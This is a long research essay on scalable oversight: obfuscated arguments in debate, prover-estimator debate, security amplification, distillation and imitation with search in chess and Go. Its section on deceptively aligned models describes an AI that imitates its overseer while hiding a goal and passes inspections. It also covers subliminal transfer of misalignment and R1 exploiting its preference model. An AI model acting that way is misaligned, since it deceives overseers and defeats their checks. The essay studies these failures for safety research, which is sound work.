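These results concern mistakes that a demonstrator would recognise. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a kind of error that even an expert can't point to. They were testing debate with human judges and debaters on physics problems, and had already closed several loopholes. One loophole let a dishonest debater make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. They fixed this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the claim, so that the opponent could question the copy about what it meant.

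They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Their recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose a debater must defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, and then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The claims "A" and "if A then F" together imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A then F". Otherwise it is A itself, since in logic "if A then F" counts as true whenever A is false. The honest opponent knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which.

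The debater can defend each of these claims in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. Every round doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one. An honest argument with 1,024 sound steps would look almost the same to this judge, since nearly every check passes in both cases.

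Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics problems they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long, and two that they had worked out less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

They also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number. A quick test proves it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number N and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below N and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048 to say which.

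Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the opponent could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. A reader suggested doing the same in physics, by debating whether an argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many problems and feel that this approach makes things messy. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it is hard to defend step by step to someone without that experience.

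### Why answer trees have the same problem

Amplification has no opponent trying to win, but its trees can still contain flaws that nobody can locate. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post describes a case in which H divides a question into subquestions, some of which X can't answer. The resulting tree may give a wrong answer, and H can't always tell it from a good one without unpacking the whole tree.

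This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a contract for a transit system has 1,000 clauses, one of which will be ruinously expensive, and X can't recognise it. H has a copy of X check each clause. Each copy reports that its clause is probably fine, which is right 99.9% of the time, and H concludes that the contract is safe. More copies wouldn't help, because none of them can recognise the bad clause.

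This difficulty did not appear in the earlier theoretical results because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With such debaters, debate could settle every problem in PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano's version, which allows questioning of saved copies, could settle problems beyond it. Barnes and Christiano now think that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, one can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the problems with a written proof that a computer can check quickly, with some use of random numbers.

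They would trust a large argument if it is either small enough for the debaters to find any flaw by searching, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

The honest side could avoid this problem by writing out the entire argument, as the doubly-efficient version of debate requires. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short in the form an AI uses may be impractically long in a form that people can judge. Writing out the entire argument also gives up the attraction of a tree, which was that nobody would have to write all of it.

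Checking more steps at random also takes more work. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses how much for a person reviewing a model's claim. In one example, an organiser checks whether a conference timetable has any conflicts. If the timetable breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. Making 300 independent random checks reduces the chance of missing it to about 5%.

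But people make mistakes as well. If the organiser wrongly rejects a sound entry 1% of the time, and rejects the timetable as soon as one check fails, a perfect timetable also has only about a 5% chance of passing. For 97% of perfect timetables to pass, the organiser could wrongly reject only about one sound entry in 10,000. The rarer a flaw is, the more reliable each check has to be. Zhang and colleagues show that, under their model of human effort, several small checks can be reliable when one large check isn't. They tested their procedure only with language models in the reviewer's place, so the reliability of human reviewers still has to be measured.

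### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the honest opponent has to do. Instead of locating the flaw, the opponent says how likely each claim is to be true. One player, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
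2. Alice divides the question into subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for these, which together imply a new probability for the original question.
3. Alice says whether Bob's first probability was too high, too low or about right. If she calls the direction correctly, she gains in proportion to the gap between his first probability and the one his new estimates imply. If she calls it wrongly, she loses by the same measure.
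4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on that.
5. In the last round, the comparison is with a human judgement instead of Bob's next estimate.

Each round is a zero-sum game between Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither player knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point if she repeats this. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

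An honest Alice wins reliably only on the assumptions that she can answer every subquestion in her argument and that the argument is stable. Stable means that if each subanswer has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4.

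With d levels of subclaims, the paper proves two results. An honest Alice who meets both assumptions has an expected score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. And for any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average score down to

P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where P(Alice is right) is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. This second result needs neither assumption. A dishonest Alice can therefore make her argument as obscure as she likes without gaining much. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

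The drawback is that some honest arguments fail too. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, one falsehood in an unknown place overturns it, so ρ is 10. With five levels, an honest Alice is then guaranteed an expected score of only one in a million, and Bob needs enormous computing power to make η smaller than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because nobody in the debate can tell which conclusions resting on unstable arguments are true, and rejecting them all is safer. Long mathematical proofs and many engineering designs are unstable in this way.

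Bob's computation also grows quickly, in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, 2³⁰ alone is about a billion, far more than the 111,111 questions in the whole tree, so the method suits arguments that split into two or three parts at a time. The theorem establishes that a good enough Bob exists, provided he can draw on the same abilities as Alice, but it doesn't establish that ordinary training would find him.

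H could use part of the idea in amplification by asking X for probabilities and distrusting any conclusion that would be reversed if they changed slightly. In the contract example, if each of 1,000 clauses independently has a 0.1% chance of being ruinous, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is. H would then know not to approve the contract, but still wouldn't know which clause to fix.

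### Messages crafted to mislead

A person in the tree may also read text that was never an honest answer. Someone might have planted it in a document that people in the tree are studying. They could also produce it by accident if they search through many arguments for the most convincing one. And an X with its own aim could write such text deliberately.

A larger tree is more likely to contain one of these messages. If one message in 100,000 would badly mislead a sensible person, a tree of 111,111 questions will contain about one even if nobody attacks it. An attacker needs to find only one that works. Voting offers little protection, because the copies that vote all share the same weakness.

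Christiano's proposed answer is security amplification, which aims to make the group harder to mislead than any of its members, mainly by limiting how much each person reads. A person receives a pointer to a long argument, rather than the argument itself, and asks others about its parts. One of them might report what the third paragraph claims, and another whether the evidence supports that claim. If the argument persuades only when someone reads all of it, nobody in the tree is exposed to its full effect.

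An attacker would then have to find a message that misleads through short, separate reports, which should be harder. Repeating the step with the improved group might make it harder still. But limiting what people read also removes context they need, as it did for the judges in Ought's film-review experiment. A limit strict enough to block every trick may also remove the tone and background that honest answers depend on, and nobody has shown that a safe balance exists.

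### A model that only appears to imitate

Everything so far assumes that X is trying to give the answers it was trained to give. Hubinger separates this assumption from the question of whether those answers are good. Even if HCH is perfectly safe, training might produce a model that behaves like HCH without having HCH's aims.

This could happen because the imitation loss depends only on X's outputs. One possible model works out what the amplified overseer would say and outputs it. Another has a different goal but predicts that developers will alter it if it answers differently, so it copies the overseer until it finds a chance to pursue that goal. The two models could have identical losses during training. Researchers call the second kind of model deceptively aligned.

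Retraining makes this worse in a way that doesn't apply to honest mistakes. Suppose each round had a 1% chance of producing a model with a hidden aim that nobody detects. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such model would be about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show how small the risk in each round has to be. An honest model that returns to a question may also correct its mistake, whereas a model with a hidden aim has a reason to give answers that keep the aim intact.

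Hubinger describes two ways to combine amplification with checks for this. In one, intermittent oversight, H and copies of an earlier X inspect the new X every time developers change the model it is learning to copy. They use tools that show how the new X reaches its answers and search for inputs that make it misbehave. If they find a problem, developers can fix it or change their approach.

Timing matters because a model that has become deceptive may start to hide the signs. Hubinger thinks it might be easier to check for a property that rules deception out, and he proposes myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without considering the answer's consequences. A model that did consider them might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict.

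The inspectors are always at least as capable as the systems that X learned to copy, but X may have found a more efficient way to do the same work, which would make it stronger than those systems. Even a model weaker than its inspectors might escape detection if hiding an aim is easier than finding one. If an earlier X has already passed inspection with a hidden aim, its copies are among the inspectors.

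Passing an inspection is weaker evidence that a model is honest when hidden aims are more common. Suppose the inspectors always pass honest models and miss one deceptive model in five. If half of all training runs produced deceptive models, about 17% of the models that passed would be deceptive. If nine runs in ten did, the figure would be 64%. Developers who retrained until a model passed could end up with a deceptive model that is good at passing inspections.

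Hubinger's other remedy is relaxed adversarial training, which makes the inspection part of the training. Training X reduces both the usual imitation loss and the amplified overseer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input that makes the model fail, which may be impossible to supply. For example, a model could behave well until someone shows it the factors of RSA-2048, which the trainers don't have. In the relaxed version, the overseer only needs to describe such a situation and estimate what X would do in it.

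This puts pressure on X both to be safe in situations that never occur in training and to look safe to the overseer, and the two differ wherever the overseer's tools are fallible. A developer who trains against an inspection can no longer treat it as an independent test. Intermittent oversight keeps the inspection more independent, but X learns nothing from it. Using some tools for training and holding others back for a final check would be a sensible compromise, as long as the two sets don't miss the same problems.

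### Traits that pass through harmless data

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that H can't always stop a bad trait from reaching X by reading the answers that X learns from and removing anything suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy answered owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

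They found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Its students learned only from lists of numbers, from which the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The students still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, against less than 1% for students of an ordinary teacher.

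The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, or a very closely matched one, because the numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights that affect only a model built the same way. Number lists written by one of OpenAI's models did not pass its preferences to a Qwen model. The researchers also argue mathematically that if teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher has moved a small step from that start, then a small step towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any data, will not move the student away from the teacher's new aim and will generally move it closer.

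Iterated amplification could easily meet this condition, because each X normally starts from the previous one's weights. A hidden aim might then survive even if every answer in the training data were harmless. Honesty and a willingness to accept correction could presumably survive in the same way, so the effect could help preserve a good X as well as a bad one.

The effect may also be weaker in amplification than in these experiments. The students copied text straight from the teacher, whereas X copies answers that H or H′ has put together from several of X's replies. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the transfer is fragile, and that rewording the prompts is usually enough to suppress it. The paper traced most of the transfer to a small number of words or digits where teachers with different preferences would have written something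 different.

If a person writes the final answers in their own words, much of the hidden signal may therefore disappear. H′ offers less protection, since developers would probably build it from the same base model as X. They could train each new X from a base with different starting weights, but would then have to pay for a full training run every round.

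## How strong can imitation with search become?

An X with no hidden aims would still have to compete with systems that developers train on reward. Christiano had little hope for a safe method if it was even ten times slower than its rivals, so it matters how much strength a system loses by copying people. Games give the cleanest measurements, because the same rating scale applies to people, programs that imitate them and programs trained to win.

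### Human moves as a starting point in Go

Imitation alone worked surprisingly well in Go. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network on professional games until it predicted 55% of the experts' moves, matching the accuracy of a strong amateur. Without looking ahead, the network beat GnuGo, a traditional search program, in 97% of games.

The 2016 AlphaGo started from the same kind of network. Further training by self-play made it a stronger player, but the search worked better with the version that only copied people. The developers' explanation was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the network trained by self-play concentrated on a single move. Self-play was more useful for the value network.

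AlphaGo Zero later showed that one network can predict professionals' moves better than another and still be the weaker player. A network can predict people better by learning their habits, including the bad ones. A network that learns by imitation also trains only on positions that people reach. Strong players rarely try a trick that other strong players would refute, so the network sees few examples of how to refute it.

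Starting from human games did not hold a Go program back for long if it then trained to win. Silver and Hassabis put AlphaGo Master, whose training began with human games, at an Elo rating of about 4,800, against about 3,700 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 is only a few hundred points higher than Master's. But the evidence from Go doesn't show how strong a program can become if it has to keep playing like a person.

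### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested whether search could make an imitator stronger without making it less human. In their general formulation, a player chooses a policy π to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward, given how the others play, and τ is a policy learned from human moves. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ:

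D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)]

It is zero when the two policies match, and grows as π favours moves that people seldom make. The constant λ sets the price of departing from human play. For a single decision in which move a has expected reward Q(a), the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people play move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. If λ is 1, the policy plays B about 22% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it plays B about 40% of the time, and if λ is 0.01, it almost always plays B.

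Ordinary MCTS already does something very similar, although it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. It gives a bonus to moves the network favours, which pulls the search towards the network's policy. For chess and Go, the researchers therefore needed only a network trained on human games and a suitable weight for the bonus. Their chess networks came from Maia, a family of programs that each imitate players of a particular rating on the website Lichess. The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly. The versions that search used 50 simulations per move.

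| Players to predict | Imitator alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull towards human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search with a suitable pull toward the imitator's choices made the programs stronger and more human-like. In both games, it won more than 85% of matches against the imitator alone, and some settings won over 90% while still predicting people's moves better than the imitator did.

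Strong chess players plan ahead, so a model that doesn't plan has trouble predicting their moves. This would explain why search improved predictions most for the highest-rated players. It would also explain why the strongest Maia network plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it copies, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

The researchers also tried Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, in a version that doesn't allow messages. Everyone moves at once, so standard MCTS doesn't work. Their new algorithm considered up to 30 likely moves for each player, looked one turn ahead and judged the results with a value network trained on human games.

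One searching program played against six copies of the imitator, and an equally strong player would average 14.3% in that setting. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it did slightly better than search without a penalty on both score and prediction. In a separate test against a mixed group of programs, it scored 32.9%, while the best search without a penalty scored 31.3% and the imitator scored 7.9%. Staying close to human play can therefore help when success depends on anticipating others.

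A penalty like this could limit how far a search in amplification strays from what a person would do, but a reward that is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, λ, can outweigh it. Suppose people take some action once in a million times, and it gets a reward of 1 while everything else gets 0. With λ = 0.1, the policy takes that action about 2% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time. The penalty completely rules out an action only if the probability of a person taking it is exactly zero.

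### A grandmaster-level player trained on human games

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million blitz games between people on Lichess. In blitz, each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie's network takes both players' ratings and the moves so far, and predicts the next move, how long the player will think about it, and who will win. The loss is the usual −log p for the move plus the squared errors of the other two predictions.

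In its search, Allie runs few simulations when its network predicts that a person would move instantly and many more when it predicts a long pause. The average is about 50 per move.

The researchers tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They grouped opponents into 200-point Elo bands and compared each version's performance in each band with its opponents' average rating.

| Version | Average skill gap | Performance against players rated about 2500 |
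|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest to the opponent's rating | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie without search, always playing the likeliest move for a 2500-rated player | 328 | 2260 |
| Allie with the same amount of search every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie with search based on thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

When set to imitate a 2500-rated player, Allie's network was more than 350 rating points too weak without search. Doubling the network's size had only a small effect on how well it predicted moves, so a larger imitator probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but a small amount of search did. Allocating the search by predicted thinking time added 210 points over spreading it evenly, so Allie gained a lot from copying when people think hard as well as what they play. Both versions with search matched human moves 55.9% of the time, about the same as the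 network alone.

The skill gap measures how well Allie matches its opponents, so a stronger program could have a larger gap. "Grandmaster level" here means a Lichess blitz rating of about 2500, which is above 99.6% of the site's players but isn't the same as the official title. Several opponents complained that Allie blundered late in games. Even so, this is good evidence that search can raise an imitator to the level of very strong human players while it still plays like them. It isn't evidence that such a system can match Stockfish or AlphaZero, which are far stronger than any person.

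Allie also shows why it would be risky to rely on human probabilities of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues found that its network gives illegal moves a combined probability of about 0.2%, although the people it learned from never played one. A chess program can delete illegal moves, but developers have no complete list of what a decent person would refuse to do.

### Beating the players it copies

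An imitator can sometimes outplay its teachers without search. Edwin Zhang and others showed this in *Transcendence* (2024) with a network trained on human chess games. A setting called temperature, T, controls how randomly such a network picks its moves. It replaces the probability p(a) of each move a with one proportional to p(a)^(1/T), so lowering T favours the most likely moves.

Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, while the rest make ten different mistakes, each played by 6% of players. An imitator with sampling temperature T = 1 finds the best move 40% of the time. With T = 0.5 it does so about 82% of the time, and as T approaches zero it always does, because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

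If 60% of players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature leads the imitator to make it every time. In *Transcendence*, networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, but a network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't improve in the same way. Similarly, Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia networks seem to outperform the people they copy, because individual mistakes average out, while the strongest one falls well short. For Allie, always playing the most likely move added about 120 points against 2500-rated opponents, much less than search did.

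Like voting among copies in an answer tree, a low temperature removes scattered mistakes but not shared ones.

### What a network keeps when the search stops

Iterated amplification also depends on how much of a slow process's ability a fast model can learn. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 2,000 Elo points lower without its search, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

The network's own rating of 3,055, without looking ahead, nearly matches that of an earlier system that did search. Silver and Hassabis put the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion at about 3,100, using 176 graphics processors. A distilled model can therefore be much weaker than the system it copies and still rival an older system that takes far longer to choose a move.

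In chess, Ruoss and others (2024) trained a network to reproduce the position evaluations of a chess engine that uses search. The network itself played at grandmaster level without searching, with a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. Allie's network is of similar size, but without search it reached only 2136 to 2260 against strong players. The tests weren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of Allie's weakness came from its training data rather than its inability to look ahead.

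This supports the distillation step in amplification, since a network that can't search may still gain a great deal from a teacher that does. But the teacher here was Stockfish, whose search follows the rules of chess to positions whose value is often clear, while H's subquestions about a transit system don't end in anything so easy to evaluate.

### How current language models combine the two

Language models begin as imitators, because people wrote most of the text used in pre-training. Developers usually then train them to copy examples of good answers. Training with rewards comes later. Some rewards reflect people's preferences between answers, and others depend on results that a program can check, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests.

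The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published training figures for R1, a model it released in January 2025. Training the underlying model took about 2.8 million hours of processor time, nearly all of it for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developing R1's reasoning took another 147,000 hours, about 5% as much. The share given to later training has since grown. For V3.2, released at the end of 2025, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for later training as for pre-training, and xAI said it trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. Most developers don't publish the split, so these cases may not be typical.

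The share of computing used for each kind of training is also a poor measure of what it contributed. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without first training it on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to above 70%. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The model had already acquired its knowledge and language through imitation, and it learned through reinforcement to use them in long chains of reasoning.

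R1 itself went through a loop much like expert iteration. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, then rewarded it for correct answers. The improved model wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones, discarding those with wrong answers. DeepSeek then trained the original pre-trained model to copy these, along with about 200,000 examples of other kinds, before a final round of reinforcement learning. The expert is a model that reasons at length and may try a problem several times, rather than a tree search as in AlphaGo Zero. Checking the answers shows which solutions succeeded, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game.

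Copying also transferred the ability to smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smaller model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained one general model on their answers. The general model was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning removed most of the difference.

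These results support Christiano's expectation that a fast model can learn from a slower or more capable one, but they don't show that human judgement could have replaced the checks. DeepSeek used a learned model of people's preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training, because R1 learned to exploit the preference model when trained with it for longer. DeepSeek also tried and abandoned an AlphaGo-style tree search over text. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a reliable value model to guide the search.

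The strongest published methods therefore start from human examples and then improve by training on results, which makes them more like AlphaGo Master than AlphaGo Zero or pure imitation. OpenAI trained its book-summarising model in a similar way but without a checkable result, and its summaries were worse than human ones on average.

### Can an imitator go on learning?

People learn as they work, so a complete imitation of a person would have to copy how they learn. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that no practical imitator can do this if its weights stay fixed after training.

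He imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the moves of another program as that program learns the video game Breakout from scratch. The other program changes its weights over a million rounds of practice, and each change builds on earlier ones. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

To continue improving as its teacher would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its input. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, identify the one it was watching and run it, but a real transformer can only use the closest approximation it is able to compute. Byrnes concludes that a transformer could copy a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of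 studying a known subject, but couldn't copy years of work that create a new field.

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment that developers could carry out. They would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then give the trained model textbooks on the subject and ask it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. A student who starts a chapter on eigenvectors has already learned what a matrix is, and that learning has changed the student's brain, but the model has to make sense of the whole subject again each time it produces a word.

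One critic replied that the model could work out what a matrix is, write down a good explanation, and build on it later. Information that took many layers of calculation to produce would then be available from the start of the next step. Byrnes answered that if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model in one pass, its own notes couldn't either. The critic thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations especially suited to itself, and doubted that automating AI research would require concepts as new as linear algebra once was.

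Another commenter attributed the limit to transformers, since a transformer with D layers can imitate only about D successive learning steps in one pass. A recurrent network doesn't have this limit, because it carries its internal state forward. A third commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning up to step 100. This shows that a network with fixed weights can keep applying a simple learning rule for longer than its training examples did. This task is much simpler than inventing a concept, because the network only has to track how well each machine has paid.

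Researchers have reported larger examples under the name "algorithm distillation", in which a model trains on records of another program's learning. Byrnes argues that these models may have learned the teacher's solutions rather than its way of finding them. He suggests ending the records while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the imitator surpasses the best performance in them. A commenter who had cited one such paper as a counterexample eventually agreed that its graph didn't settle the question.

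In an earlier exchange, Byrnes gave a chess example. An imitator would study AlphaZero's progress from beginner to a rating of 2500, then try to continue to 3500 with its own weights fixed. His opponent first agreed that this would fail, but later said that a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did. Someone else described how a language model might run the search in text. The model could take around 200 Go positions with estimates of their value as input, look a few moves ahead, revise the estimates and then train on the revised estimates. Training changes the weights, so this proposal doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim about a model with fixed weights.

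Iterated amplification also changes the weights, because X trains on new answers throughout. Byrnes's main argument therefore applies only to what the copies can do before the next update. Until then, new ideas have to be kept in notes that other copies can understand. Players in Ought's relay faced a similar problem, since a new reader could spend a whole turn catching up.

Byrnes also thinks a closed group of language models can't invent useful new concepts and then train them into their own weights. If true, this would be much more damaging to amplification. When a commenter pointed to a recent success in mathematics, he replied that the system had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before such programs existed. He left the question for future results to settle. The argument about frozen weights is persuasive for today's transformers,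 but it doesn't establish this broader claim. A model that produced a new field of ideas would refute it.

Developers could add a separate system that keeps learning from reward, but they would lose part of the safety case for imitation. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program that copies people who are kind to the ghosts. If it goes on training to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts.

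### What the result of a game contributes

Allie learned only from human games, but its value network trained on who won each of the 91 million games. Its estimates predicted the winner about as well as Stockfish's did. The value networks in Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments also learned from human games, whose final scores follow from the rules. In both cases, the rules of the game determined what counted as success, even though the moves came from people.

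A search needs such an estimate to distinguish good moves from bad ones. In amplification, the estimate has to come from H and X, so a longer search can find more plans that exploit gaps in their judgement. A penalty for departing from human behaviour would limit the damage, but the developers would have no win rate to use in setting its weight, λ.

They would also struggle to measure what they had built. Allie's network matched human moves almost as often as the versions that searched, so without ratings nobody would have known that it was more than 350 points too weak. An X that copied experts' reports on transit systems equally well could have a similar weakness, and comparing its wording with theirs would not reveal it.

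Researchers could study this directly in chess by training a value network only on players' opinions about who is ahead, without game results, then adding search. They would use real games only to measure how well the system plays. If search still raised the imitator's rating from about 2100 to 2500, the evidence from chess would apply much more closely to tasks where H has only opinions.
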